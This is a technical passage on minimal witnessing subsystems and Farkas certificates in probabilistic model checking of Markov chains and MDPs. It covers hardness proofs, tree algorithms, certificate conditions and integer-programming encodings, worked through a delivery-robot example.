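The general proof shows that only a clique can meet the threshold within the size limit. Let k be at least 3, since smaller cases are trivial, and suppose that a witness within the limit keeps a vertices and b edges. To meet the threshold, it needs at least k(k − 1) successful runs. Each edge lies on at most two of these runs, so b ≥ k(k − 1)/2. The size limit then gives a ≤ k.

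Now count the runs from above. Among a vertices there are a(a − 1)/2 pairs, so at most that many edges have both ends in the witness. Every other kept edge lies on at most one successful run. The number of successful runs is therefore at most b + a(a − 1)/2. Since a + b is at most k + k(k − 1)/2,

number of successful runs ≤ k(k + 1)/2 + a(a − 3)/2.

For a = k, the right-hand side is exactly k(k − 1), the number required. For smaller a it is too low, except when k = 3 and a = 0, where it also equals 6. That case is impossible because a subsystem without vertices has no successful runs. So a must equal k, and every bound in the count must hold with equality. The witness therefore keeps exactly k(k − 1)/2 edges, each joining two of the k kept vertices, so those vertices form a clique.

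A fast program for the witness problem would thus also quickly determine whether a graph contains a clique. Funke and colleagues note that the same argument, with adjusted limits and thresholds, applies to the transition-minimal and size-minimal versions. Wimmer and colleagues proved that the version with labels is also NP-complete by translating a different problem into it.

The triangle example also shows that deleting states one at a time can miss the smallest witness. If a program deletes vertex 1 first, vertices 2, 3 and 4 and all four edges remain. The probability is still 6/16, but any further deletion lowers it, so the program stops with an irreducible witness of ten states. Deleting vertex 4 first would have led to the smallest witness, which has nine states.

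### Trees are easy

In the clique construction, two vertices share each edge state, so the value of keeping an edge state depends on what else the subsystem keeps. Such sharing cannot occur if the Markov chain is a tree, in which every state except s0, goal and fail has exactly one predecessor. Funke and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a smallest witness for trees in polynomial time.

The algorithm works from the leaves up to s0. For each state q and each number i, it computes l_q(i), the highest probability of reaching goal from q that a subsystem can achieve with at most i states from q downwards. With no states this is 0. Suppose q moves directly to goal with probability b(q) and to two other states, q1 and q2, with probabilities μ1 and μ2. One of the i + 1 available states is q itself, and the algorithm tries every way of dividing the other i between the two branches:

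l_q(i + 1) = b(q) + max over j = 0, …, i of [μ1 · l_q1(j) + μ2 · l_q2(i − j)].

For a leaf, only the term b(q) remains. The number of states in a smallest witness is the smallest i for which l_s0(i) ≥ λ. If the algorithm also records the best division at each step, it can recover the states of that witness.

As an example, let s0 lead to x and y with probability 1/2 each. The chain reaches goal from x with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. It always moves from y to z and from z to goal.

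| States allowed | Best value from x | Best value from y | Best value from s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |

The best subsystem with two states is {s0, x}, but the best with three is {s0, y, z}, which does not contain x. A program that only added states to its best subsystem so far would miss the three-state one, so the algorithm keeps a value for every number of states.

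If a state has more than two next states, the algorithm first splits the step into a series of two-way steps. An auxiliary state leads either to the first next state or to another auxiliary state, from which the run continues to one of the others. The algorithm scales the probabilities so that each original next state keeps its overall probability, and it does not count auxiliary states towards the size of the witness. The running time grows at most with the cube of the number of states, including the auxiliary ones.

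The algorithm is for Markov chains. With a universal bound on an MDP, the same choice of states must work for every action, and the best choice for one action may be poor for another. If the delivery robot's subsystem may contain two states besides s0, the best pair under route α is a and b, with probability 0.92, but under route β it is a and c, with probability 0.905. A single best value per state and budget cannot capture the fact that the best pair depends on the route.

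### Narrow models can still be hard

Many NP-hard problems on graphs become easy when the graph resembles a tree, as control-flow graphs of programs in languages such as Java and C do under certain restrictions on the syntax. One such problem is deciding whether the vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. However, *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* proves that finding a smallest witness remains NP-hard even in models that are close to a single path.

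To measure this closeness, we divide the states into blocks and draw an arrow from one block to another if some transition leads from the first to the second. If the blocks and arrows form a single path, the division is a directed path partition. Its width is the number of states in its largest block, and the directed path-partition width of a model is the smallest width among all such partitions. A simple chain of states has width 1. The clique construction also has layers in a fixed order, but they grow with the graph. The 2021 proof uses models of width only 6, however long they are. Because a small directed path-partition width implies a small width under several other measures, including ordinary tree width, the result also rules out an efficient algorithm for models where those widths are small, unless P = NP.

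The proof goes through a problem about matrices. In a chain that moves from layer to layer, the transition probabilities between neighbouring layers form a matrix. The probability of reaching goal is the product of these matrices, with a row vector of initial probabilities in front and a column vector of final probabilities behind. In the matrix-pair chain problem, the input consists of n pairs of matrices, a row vector ι, a column vector f and a threshold λ. The question is whether one can choose one matrix from each pair so that

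ι · M1 · M2 · … · Mn · f ≥ λ,

where Mi is the matrix chosen from the i-th pair.

This problem is hard even for matrices with two rows and two columns, because the partition problem, another of Karp's 21, can be translated into it. The partition problem asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with the same sum. Each number becomes a choice between two matrices that rotate the plane through an angle proportional to the number, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Choosing a matrix puts the number in one of the two groups. With ι and f both equal to (1/2, 1/2) and λ = 1/2, the product meets the threshold only if the rotations cancel. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, they cancel if the rotation for 3 is in one direction and the rotations for 1 and 2 are in the other. Exact rotation matrices may contain irrational numbers, so the full proof uses close rational approximations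 and a slightly lower threshold.

Rotation matrices also contain negative entries, which cannot be probabilities. The proof therefore moves the problem into three dimensions. Each step rotates vectors in the plane perpendicular to the direction (1, 1, 1) and stretches them along that direction enough to make all matrix entries nonnegative. This stretching adds a known amount to the final product, so the proof raises the threshold by the same amount.

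The last step turns the matrices into a Markov chain. Each of the n layers has six states, a left triple and a right triple. Transitions out of the left triple use the probabilities from one matrix of the pair, and transitions out of the right triple use those from the other. Three final states and goal follow the last layer. A subsystem that keeps one complete triple per layer, the final states, and goal has 3n + 4 states, and its probability of reaching goal is given by the corresponding matrix product.

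A subsystem of the same size could split triples, for example by keeping two states of a left triple and one of the right. The proof gives such subsystems a lower probability of reaching goal than any that keep triples whole. It does this by connecting the three states of each triple in a cycle, which a run leaves with only a very small probability at each step. If one state of the cycle is missing, almost all runs leave the subsystem before they reach the next layer.

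This construction requires extremely precise probabilities. All matrix entries must lie between 1/12 − ε and 1/12, where ε satisfies

12ε < 1/3 · (1/12 − ε)^(n+2).

With only ten layers, ε must be below about 3 · 10^−15. Few engineers know a failure rate to fifteen decimal places, so the proof leaves open whether the problem is hard for narrow models with rounder probabilities. The clique construction avoids this weakness because it uses only the probabilities 1/n, 1, and whatever remains for fail, but its models are wide.

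### What this means for real models

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a smallest witness in polynomial time for every model. This is a worst-case result, and finding one for a model of a particular protocol or robot may be much easier. The number of states in the model is a poor guide to the difficulty.

Wimmer and colleagues list the smallest critical subsystems (witnesses for existential bounds) that one of their earlier programs found for a set of standard models. The program used integer programming, with a time limit of ten minutes per model.

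| Model | States | Smallest subsystem found | Proved smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-coin protocol | 144 | 13 | Yes |
| Shared-coin protocol, larger version | 272 | 25 | No |
| FireWire leader election | 1,743 | 412 | Yes |
| FireWire leader election, longer delay | 33,425 | 412 | No |
| Wireless LAN, one collision | 96,419 | 7 | Yes |
| Wireless LAN, two collisions | 96,420 | 121 | No |

The program completely solved a model with more than 96,000 states but could not finish one with 272. The two wireless models differ by a single state. The goal in one is a single collision, for which seven states are enough, while the goal in the other is a second collision, which requires a longer and more varied sequence of events.

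The unproved results may well be optimal. For two collisions, the program proved that the minimum is 121 states in a smaller version of the wireless model, which has 6,063 states, and it found subsystems of the same size in the larger versions. The FireWire figures follow the same pattern. Wimmer and colleagues suspect, from related experiments on minimal sets of commands, that the solver often finds a very good or even optimal solution quickly and then spends the remaining time trying unsuccessfully to prove that nothing smaller exists.

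A reviewer usually does not need this last proof. A subsystem with 121 states establishes the bound whether or not one with 120 exists, and checking it takes only polynomial time. The hardness results therefore limit what an author can claim about a witness's size, but not its value as evidence. An author can easily verify that nothing in the witness is superfluous, but proving that no smaller witness exists may be infeasible even for a model with a few hundred states.

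## Farkas certificates: numbers that prove the bound and mark out the witness

To check a large witness on its own, a reviewer has to run a model checker again, and a reviewer who distrusted the first run has little reason to trust the second. With the Farkas certificates of Funke and colleagues, the reviewer instead computes one short sum for each state and action. The numbers in the certificate also determine which states the witness has to contain.

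### Certifying algorithms

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in model checkers: ordinary bugs, methods that are unsound without their designers knowing it, rounding in floating-point arithmetic, and faults in outside software such as commercial solvers. A certifying algorithm protects the user against all four. It returns each answer with a certificate that anyone can use to check that the answer is correct, however the algorithm found it. For example, a program that declares 8,051 composite can return the factors 83 and 97, which can be checked with one multiplication even though finding them may take a long search.

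*GraphTrials* (2024), a paper on visual proofs in graph theory, summarises McConnell and co-authors' general definition of a certifying algorithm. For an input x, the algorithm returns an output y and a certificate w. There must be a test of x, y and w that succeeds only if y is the right output for x. The test must be easy to carry out, and the proof that success implies correctness must be simple. *GraphTrials* acknowledges that "easy" and "simple" are vague, but limiting the test's running time can make "easy" precise. For a probability bound, x is the MDP together with the claimed bound, y is the answer "the claim holds", w is a vector of numbers, and the test is whether w satisfies a set of linear inequalities.

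According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), the algorithm library LEDA has worked this way since about 1995, and for several years nobody found an error in its graph algorithms despite intensive use. LEDA's users can run a checker after every execution of an algorithm (*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, 2013). A wrong output could have gone unnoticed only if the checker had also accepted an invalid certificate. This literature often calls w a "witness", but below, "certificate" always means the numbers and "witness" always means the subsystem.

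A subsystem alone is a poor certificate because, as Chatterjee and colleagues observe, checking a subsystem takes more computation than checking inequalities state by state. A scheduler offered as proof of an existential bound has a similar weakness. As *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out, the user still has to compute a probability in the Markov chain that the scheduler induces.

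### The matrix and the four conditions

Let S be the set of all states except goal and fail. Funke and colleagues write the model as a matrix **A** and a vector **b**. Bold type marks vectors and matrices here, so **b** has nothing to do with the robot's place b. The matrix has a row for each pair of a state s and an action α available in s, and a column for each state t in S. The entry in row (s, α) and column t is −P(s, α, t), with 1 added if t is s itself. The entry of **b** in that row is P(s, α, goal). For the robot:

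| Row | s0 | a | b | c | Entry of **b** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, α | 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| s0, β | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| a, drive on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| b, drive on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| c, drive on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Now let **z** be a vector with one number z(s) for each state in S. Row (s, α) of the inequality **Az** ≤ **b** is the same as

z(s) ≤ P(s, α, goal) + Σ P(s, α, t) · z(t), with the sum over all t in S.

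The right-hand side is the average value after one step of α, where goal counts as 1 and fail as 0. The inequality therefore requires every action in s to give an average of at least z(s).

The other type of certificate is a vector **y** with one number y(s, α) ≥ 0 for each row of the matrix. Let **δ** be the vector with 1 at s0 and 0 at every other state. The four kinds of threshold claim have the following certificates.

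| Claim | Certificate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ λ | **z** | **Az** ≤ **b** and z(s0) ≥ λ |
| Pr^max(reach goal) ≥ λ | **y** ≥ 0 | **yA** ≤ **δ** and **yb** ≥ λ |
| Pr^min(reach goal) ≤ λ | **y** ≥ 0 | **yA** ≥ **δ** and **yb** ≤ λ |
| Pr^max(reach goal) ≤ λ | **z** | **Az** ≥ **b** and z(s0) ≤ λ |

For a strict claim, such as Pr^min(reach goal) > λ, the only change is that the comparison with λ becomes strict. Funke and colleagues prove that a claim is true exactly when it has a certificate, which is a vector that meets the claim's conditions. The certificate is of type **z** for claims about all schedulers and type **y** for claims about some scheduler.

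### Proof of the universal bound

For the universal bound, we have to show that **Az** ≤ **b** implies z(s) ≤ Pr^min(reach goal from s) for every state s. Funke and colleagues derive this from a linear program whose solution is the vector of minimal probabilities. We can also prove it directly by repeated substitution.

Let σ be any memoryless deterministic scheduler. Let **Q** be the matrix of its transition probabilities between the states in S, and **g** the vector of its probabilities of moving to goal in one step. The rows of **Az** ≤ **b** that belong to the actions of σ give

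**z** ≤ **g** + **Qz**.

Since **Q** has no negative entries, the inequality remains true if we replace **z** on the right by the larger vector **g** + **Qz**. Repeating this gives, for every n,

**z** ≤ **g** + **Qg** + **Q**²**g** + … + **Q**^(n−1)**g** + **Q**^n**z**.

The entries of **Q**^k**g** are the probabilities of reaching goal in exactly k + 1 steps, so the sum of these terms tends to the probability of reaching goal under σ. The entries of **Q**^n are the probabilities of still being in particular states of S after n steps. They tend to 0 because the system reaches goal or fail with probability 1, so the last term also tends to 0. Hence z(s) is at most the probability of reaching goal from s under σ. This holds for every σ, including one that minimizes that probability.

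Conversely, if the bound is true, the vector of minimal probabilities is a certificate. The minimal probability in s is the lowest average over the actions in s, so it satisfies the inequality for each action. The same argument with all the inequalities reversed proves the last row of the table, because **Az** ≥ **b** makes z(s) at least as large as the probability under any scheduler.

### Checking the robot's guarantee by hand

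To certify the guarantee Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ 0.85, we can take z(s0) = 0.855, z(a) = 0.95, z(b) = 0.8 and z(c) = 0. The reviewer then checks five inequalities.

| Row | z(s) | Average after one step |
|---|---|---|
| s0, α | 0.855 | 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.92 |
| s0, β | 0.855 | 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.855 |
| a, drive on | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| b, drive on | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| c, drive on | 0 | 0.5 |

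No number in the middle column exceeds the one to its right, and z(s0) is at least 0.85, so the bound holds. The reviewer didn't need to find the worst scheduler to confirm this. In the earlier example with twenty states and two actions in each, a reviewer would check forty inequalities instead of more than a million schedulers.

Each entry of **z** is a lower bound on the probability of success from that state under any scheduler. The entry for a means that the robot delivers the parcel from a with probability at least 0.95. The entry for c is a valid bound but far below the actual probability of 0.5. Entries may be lower than the actual probabilities as long as z(s0) still reaches the threshold.

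The proof assumes that every run ends. Without this assumption, a vector can pass the test even though the bound is false. If s0 has the extra action "wait", the true minimum drops to 0, but the vector above still passes because the inequality for "wait" is only z(s0) ≤ z(s0). A checker must therefore also confirm that the model has no end components apart from goal and fail, and there are separate certificates for this. The fixed-point certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues use nearly the same inequalities but do not need the assumption.

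Jantsch and colleagues let their checker accept inequalities that fail by a small tolerance t, because solvers and numerical libraries return slightly inexact numbers. Repeating the substitution above with an extra t in every row shows that the true minimum may be below λ by as much as t · (1 + E), where E is the expected number of steps before a run ends under the worst scheduler. For the robot, E is 2, so the error is at most 3t. If runs last a million steps on average, a tolerance of one millionth allows an error of about 1, so the check no longer proves anything.

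A certificate with slack in every inequality stays valid under small rounding errors. The vector (0.852, 0.949, 0.79, 0), with the states in the order s0, a, b, c, is one such certificate for the robot's guarantee. Jantsch and colleagues suggest searching for such vectors, which exist only if the threshold is below the true minimum. At λ = 0.905, the true minimum, z(s0) must be exactly 0.905, which leaves no slack.

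### Farkas' lemma and the existential bound

An existential bound needs a different kind of proof, because **z** can only show that every scheduler is good enough or that none is. Funke and colleagues obtain the conditions for **y** from a result that the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas published in 1902. For any matrix **M** and vector **d**, exactly one of the following is true:

- There is a vector **x** ≥ 0 with **Mx** ≤ **d**.
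- There is a vector **w** ≥ 0 with **wM** ≥ 0 and **wd** < 0.

In other words, either a system of linear inequalities has a nonnegative solution, or we can multiply the inequalities by nonnegative numbers and add them to get a contradiction. For example, x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 have no common solution, and their sum is 0 ≤ −1. Both statements cannot be true together, since **wMx** would have to be negative and nonnegative at once, so the lemma's main claim is that one of them is always true.

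To apply it to Pr^max(reach goal) ≥ λ, suppose that no **y** ≥ 0 satisfies **yA** ≤ **δ** and **yb** ≥ λ. By the lemma, there are then multipliers that lead to a contradiction. They consist of a number z(s) ≥ 0 for each state, which multiplies the corresponding inequality in **yA** ≤ **δ**, and a number r ≥ 0, which multiplies −**yb** ≤ −λ. They satisfy

**Az** ≥ r**b** and z(s0) < rλ.

r cannot be 0, because z(s0) would then be negative, so we can divide by r. The vector **z**/r satisfies the conditions for the claim Pr^max(reach goal) < λ, so that claim is true. Hence, if Pr^max(reach goal) is at least λ, a certificate **y** must exist.

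We also need the converse, that such a **y** really proves the bound. Let **p** be the vector of maximal probabilities of reaching goal. It is nonnegative and satisfies **Ap** ≥ **b**, since no action offers an average above the maximum. Then

λ ≤ **yb** ≤ **yAp** ≤ **δp** = Pr^max(reach goal).

The second step uses **y** ≥ 0 and the third uses **p** ≥ 0. The argument does not require runs to end, so an existential certificate would stay valid if we added the action "wait" to the robot. If we replace **p** with the vector of minimal probabilities and reverse the inequalities, the same argument proves that a **y** with **yA** ≥ **δ** and **yb** ≤ λ certifies Pr^min(reach goal) ≤ λ.

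### What the numbers in y count

Written out for a state t, the condition **yA** ≤ **δ** says that the sum of y(t, α) over the actions in t is at most

δ(t) + Σ P(s, α, t) · y(s, α), with the sum over all rows (s, α).

One can think of **y** as a flow through the model. One unit enters at s0, each action splits its share according to the transition probabilities, and no state can pass on more than it receives. The number **yb** is the amount that reaches goal. Some flow may be lost along the way because the condition is an inequality.

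To certify Pr^max(reach goal) ≥ 0.85, we can send the whole unit of flow along β and use only the part that arrives at a. This gives y(s0, β) = 1, y(a, drive on) = 0.9, and zero for every other entry.

| State | Flow passed on | Flow available |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.8 · 0 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 |
| b | 0 | 0.2 · 0 = 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 |

The amount that reaches goal is **yb** = 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855, which is above the threshold. The 0.1 that flows into c does not contribute to this amount.

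The certificate also defines a scheduler, which chooses actions in each state in proportion to their entries in **y**. In states where all entries are 0, it can choose any action. Funke and colleagues prove that y(s, α) is at most the expected number of times that this scheduler takes action α in state s. The proof repeats the substitution argument with **y** on the left of the matrix. If **h** is the vector of total flow per state and **Q** is the scheduler's transition matrix, the condition becomes **h** ≤ **δ** + **hQ**. Repeated substitution gives **h** ≤ **δ** + **δQ** + **δQ**² + …, where the right-hand side contains the expected number of visits to each state.

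Under β, the robot visits s0 once, state a 0.9 times and state c 0.1 times on average. The certificate leaves out the visits to c, just as **z** above has value 0 at c. In a model with loops, entries can be larger than 1. If the robot stayed in state a for another step with probability 1/2 each time, every arrival at a would lead to two visits on average.

A **y** of this kind concerns only the initial state, but Baier and colleagues show how to certify the maximal probabilities in all states. They replace **δ** by a vector of ones, so that one unit of flow enters at each state, and combine **y** with a vector **z** that satisfies **Az** ≥ **b**. Each z(s) is then an upper bound on the maximal probability from s and exceeds it by at most the sum of the entries of **z** minus **yb**. For the robot, if **z** holds the true maxima 0.92, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5, its entries add up to 3.17. The flow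 that follows α also gives **yb** = 3.17, so the difference is 0 and the two vectors together prove all four values exactly.

### From certificates to witnesses and back

The support of a vector is the set of positions where it is greater than zero. The support of the robot's universal certificate is s0, a and b, the states of the smallest witness for λ = 0.85. The support of the existential certificate is β in s0 and "drive on" in a, which gives both the witness {s0, a} and the route it needs. This correspondence between supports and witnesses is an instance of the main theorem of Funke and colleagues.

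The theorem for universal bounds is that a set R of states induces a witness for Pr^min(reach goal) ≥ λ if and only if this bound has a certificate **z** ≥ 0 whose support lies inside R. Requiring **z** ≥ 0 is not a significant restriction, because replacing negative entries by 0 turns any certificate into a nonnegative one.

To get from the certificate to the witness, take a state s in R and look at its inequalities:

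z(s) ≤ P(s, α, goal) + Σ P(s, α, t) · z(t).

All states outside R have z(t) = 0, so they contribute nothing to the sum. Redirecting their incoming transitions to fail, which also counts as 0, leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The numbers z(s) for the states in R therefore satisfy all the inequalities of the subsystem, and the minimal probability of reaching goal there is at least z(s0) ≥ λ. In the robot's certificate, c has the value 0, so the calculation for β, 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0, is the same whether the robot enters c or crashes at once.

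To turn a witness into a certificate, let z(s) be the minimal probability of reaching goal from s in the subsystem, and set z(s) = 0 for all deleted states. The inequalities hold for the kept states because their values are the minimal probabilities in the subsystem, and for the deleted states because 0 is never larger than a sum of nonnegative numbers. Also, z(s0) ≥ λ because the subsystem is a witness. In {s0, a, b}, the minimal probabilities are 0.855, 0.95 and 0.8, the numbers checked above.

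The support may be smaller than R. For example, the full robot model is also a witness for 0.85, but the support {s0, a, b} contains only three of its four states. A certificate can therefore show that a witness has unnecessary states.

For existential bounds, R is a set of state-action pairs. The subsystem keeps the states that occur in R, and any of their actions that are not in R lead to fail with probability 1. It is a witness for Pr^max(reach goal) ≥ λ if and only if there is a certificate **y** whose support lies inside R. Deleting everything outside the support of such a **y** removes only actions that carry no flow and states with no outgoing flow, so the same amount still reaches goal. Conversely, the best scheduler for a witness needs only actions in R, because the others lead straight to fail. The expected numbers of times this scheduler takes each action in the subsystem, with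 zeros for everything deleted, form the required **y**.

An engineer can therefore hand over a witness with its certificate and spare the reviewer a second model-checking run. Jantsch remarks that a Farkas certificate alone does not explain why a bound holds, and some certificates have no zeros. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) extends certificates of this family beyond MDPs to games in which an opponent controls some of the choices.

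### The smallest witness is a corner of a polytope

By the theorem, finding a witness with few states amounts to finding a certificate with many zeros. The nonnegative certificates for a given universal bound form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, in a space with one dimension per state. The sides are flat because the inequalities are linear, and the region is bounded because every z(s) lies between 0 and the minimal probability from s. The certificates **y** for an existential bound also form a polytope, in a space with one dimension per row of **A**.

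The chain from the discussion of size, which has one branch through u and w and the other through v1, v2 and v3, shows where the zeros are in the polytope. The table gives three certificates for the bound Pr(reach goal) ≥ 1/2.

| Certificate | s0 | u | w | v1 | v2 | v3 | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the u branch | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the v branch | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
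| Average of both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The average satisfies all the inequalities and so proves the bound, but its support is the whole model. In general, the average of two certificates is a certificate whose support contains the supports of both. We should therefore look for certificates with many zeros at the vertices of the polytope, the corner points that do not lie between any two of its other points.

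Funke and colleagues prove that some vertex of the polytope has at least as many zeros as any certificate. If a certificate has the most zeros possible, all certificates that are zero wherever it is form a face of the polytope, just as all points of a cube with height 0 form its bottom side. This face has a vertex, which is also a vertex of the whole polytope and has at least as many zeros as the original certificate. So a vertex with the most zeros gives a state-minimal witness for the universal bound.

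For an existential bound, a vertex **y** with the most zeros determines a smallest witness and a memoryless deterministic scheduler that meets the bound in it. Each entry of **y** belongs to a state-action pair, so using a second action in the same state adds a nonzero entry. A vertex with the most zeros therefore uses exactly one action in each state that it keeps. The robot's **y** has three zeros among its five entries and uses β. A certificate for α must send flow through both a and b to reach 0.85, which leaves only two zeros.

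Several vertices can have the same support. For the robot's universal bound, (0.85, 0.95, 0.45, 0) is another vertex with support {s0, a, b}. Its entry for b is only 0.45, so the bound of 0.85 would still hold if the chance of delivering the parcel from b fell from 0.8 to 0.45, because the same four numbers would still satisfy every inequality. Such certificates all give witnesses of the same size, but an engineer can use them to see how much safety margin the kept states have.

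Finding a smallest witness means solving the polytope's linear inequalities with as many variables as possible equal to zero, which an integer program can express. The problem is still NP-hard, and a polytope can have an enormous number of vertices.

### Why upper bounds have to change form first

Zeros mark superfluous states only in certificates for lower bounds, where 0 is always a safe underestimate. In a certificate **z** for an upper bound on Pr^max(reach goal), each entry must be at least as large as the true maximum from its state, so it can be 0 only if goal is unreachable from there. For example, any certificate for the true claim that the robot delivers the parcel with probability at most 0.93 has entries of at least 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 for a, b and c, so its support is the whole model.

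Certificates for Pr^min(reach goal) ≤ λ have a related limitation. Their support must include every state the chosen actions can lead to, because the condition **yA** ≥ **δ** does not allow any flow to go missing. To prove that some route delivers the parcel with probability at most 0.91, we can again send one unit along β, but we now have to count the 0.1 that reaches c, since leaving out c would break the condition. The total is then 0.905.

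An upper bound on crashes is different, because it becomes a lower bound on deliveries when every run ends in goal or fail. Subtracting each entry of the robot's **z** from 1 gives 0.145 for s0, 0.05 for a, 0.2 for b and 1 for c. These numbers satisfy the conditions in the last row of the table of certificates, with fail in place of goal, and prove directly that the robot crashes with probability at most 0.145. None of them is 0, and the state that the witness leaves out, c, has the value 1, which amounts to assuming that a crash from c is certain.

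## Algorithms for small and smallest witnesses

Exact methods guarantee a smallest witness but may take exponential time because the problem is NP-complete. Heuristics return a small witness quickly, but they cannot guarantee that no smaller one exists.

### Collecting probable paths

The most direct heuristic collects successful paths, the most probable first, until their states form a witness. Jansen, Ábrahám and colleagues (2012), in *The COMICS Tool*, describe a program that does this for Markov chains. Its global search repeats three steps:

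1. Find the most probable path from s0 to goal that the search has not used yet.
2. Add the states and transitions of this path to the subsystem.
3. Compute the probability of reaching goal inside the subsystem, and stop if it meets the threshold.

In a chain with loops, the next most probable path may only repeat a loop and add no new states, so COMICS also offers a local search. After the first path, this search looks for probable path fragments that start in the subsystem and lead to goal or back into the subsystem. Quatmann, Jansen and colleagues describe a version for models with costs in *Counterexamples for Expected Rewards*. They find each fragment with a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm that looks for the largest product of values along a path instead of the smallest sum of lengths. To save time, they recompute the total only after the subsystem has grown by a fixed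 fraction of the model's states. The local search ranks a fragment by the probabilities inside it, so it may add a likely detour from a state that the system rarely reaches.

Both searches end with a witness if the threshold is below the true probability, but the witness may be larger than necessary. In the tree from the discussion of size, s0 leads to x and y with probability 1/2 each. The chain reaches goal from x with probability 0.6, and from y it always reaches goal through z. For λ = 0.3, the two states {s0, x} are enough. But the most probable path goes through y and z, so a path search stops with the three states {s0, y, z}.

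COMICS can also simplify the chain before searching it. It replaces each strongly connected component, a maximal set of states that can all reach one another, with a single state. The new state's transition probabilities are the total probabilities of leaving the component by each exit. The user finds a subsystem of the simplified chain, opens the components that look interesting, and searches again. Jansen and colleagues expect that in models with millions of states, users will often learn enough before opening every component.

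Path search does not extend easily to universal bounds because the collected paths would have to suffice under every scheduler. The methods based on Farkas certificates avoid this problem.

### Listing the vertices

The certificates for a bound form a polytope, and a vertex with the most zeros gives a smallest witness. An exact algorithm could therefore list all vertices and count their zeros. The polytope for the delivery robot's universal bound at λ = 0.85 has twelve vertices. Six have z(c) = 0, the other six have z(c) = 0.5, and no other entry is 0 at any vertex. A smallest witness therefore consists of the three states s0, a and b.

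The list of vertices can become far too long as the number of states grows. A cube in n dimensions has 2n sides but 2^n vertices, and a polytope of certificates has one dimension per state or per state-action pair. Funke and colleagues tried vertex enumeration with the mathematics program SageMath and report that it did not scale well with the number of states. They also found no enumeration software that handles sparse matrices, in which almost all entries are 0. The matrix **A** of a large model is usually sparse because each action leads to only a few states.

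### An exact integer program

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can search for the vertex without listing the others. For a universal bound, Funke and colleagues add a variable σ(s) for each state s, which must be 0 or 1, and solve

minimise Σ σ(s), with the sum over all states s other than goal and fail,

subject to **Az** ≤ **b**, z(s0) ≥ λ, and 0 ≤ z(s) ≤ σ(s) for every s.

If σ(s) is 0, then z(s) must be 0, and s is not in the witness. If σ(s) is 1, the condition z(s) ≤ 1 adds no restriction, because an entry of a certificate never exceeds the minimal probability of reaching goal from its state. The sum therefore counts the states of the witness, and its minimum is the size of a smallest witness.

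MILP solvers usually combine branching with lower bounds. They first solve the relaxation, in which σ(s) may be any number between 0 and 1. For the robot, its minimum is 2.25, with σ(b) = 0.45. The solver can then split the problem into two cases:

- If σ(b) = 0, then z(b) = 0, and route α gives an average of at most 0.8 · 0.95 = 0.76. The bound of 0.85 is out of reach, so the solver drops this case.
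- If σ(b) = 1, the relaxation has a minimum of about 2.79. Any witness in this case has at least three states, and {s0, a, b} has exactly three.

A solver that runs out of time still returns the best witness found so far and a lower bound on the size of the smallest one. If, for example, the witness has 121 states and the bound is 115, the witness is at most six states larger than the smallest.

For an existential bound, the certificate is a vector **y** of flows, whose entries can be larger than 1 in a model with loops. The program therefore has a variable σ(s, α) for each state-action pair and the condition

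y(s, α) ≤ K · σ(s, α),

where K is a number that no entry of any certificate exceeds. Funke and colleagues obtain K from an ordinary linear program that maximises the sum of all entries. For the robot, K is 2, since each trip consists of two moves. The integer program then returns the pairs (s0, β) and (a, drive on), and thus the witness {s0, a}.

A large K does not affect the result, but it weakens the lower bounds, because σ(s, α) can be as small as y(s, α)/K in the relaxation. For the robot's existential bound, the relaxation's minimum is only about 0.92, although the smallest witness has two states. If runs can repeat loops thousands of times, K can be in the thousands.

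### Choosing the scheduler inside the program

The older integer program of Wimmer and colleagues, from 2012, chooses the scheduler explicitly. It has three types of variable: x(s), which is 1 if the subsystem keeps state s, σ(s, α), which is 1 if the scheduler picks action α in s, and p(s), a lower estimate of the probability of reaching goal from s. For s0 in the robot model, the conditions are

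p(s0) ≤ (1 − σ(s0, α)) + 0.8 · p(a) + 0.2 · p(b),

p(s0) ≤ (1 − σ(s0, β)) + 0.9 · p(a) + 0.1 · p(c),

σ(s0, α) + σ(s0, β) = x(s0).

If the scheduler picks β, the second line limits p(s0) to the average after β. The first line then has no effect, because its right side includes an extra 1 and no probability exceeds 1. The program also requires p(s) ≤ x(s) for every state s and p(s0) above the threshold. Without the terms in σ, the inequalities for both actions would apply at once, and the program would search for a universal witness.

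The objective is to minimise the number of kept states minus p(s0)/2. The second term makes the solver return a subsystem with the highest probability among the smallest ones. This term is at most 1/2, so keeping an extra state to raise the probability would always increase the objective value.

This encoding can fail if the model has end components. If the robot could also wait in s0, the condition for that action would be

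p(s0) ≤ (1 − σ(s0, wait)) + p(s0),

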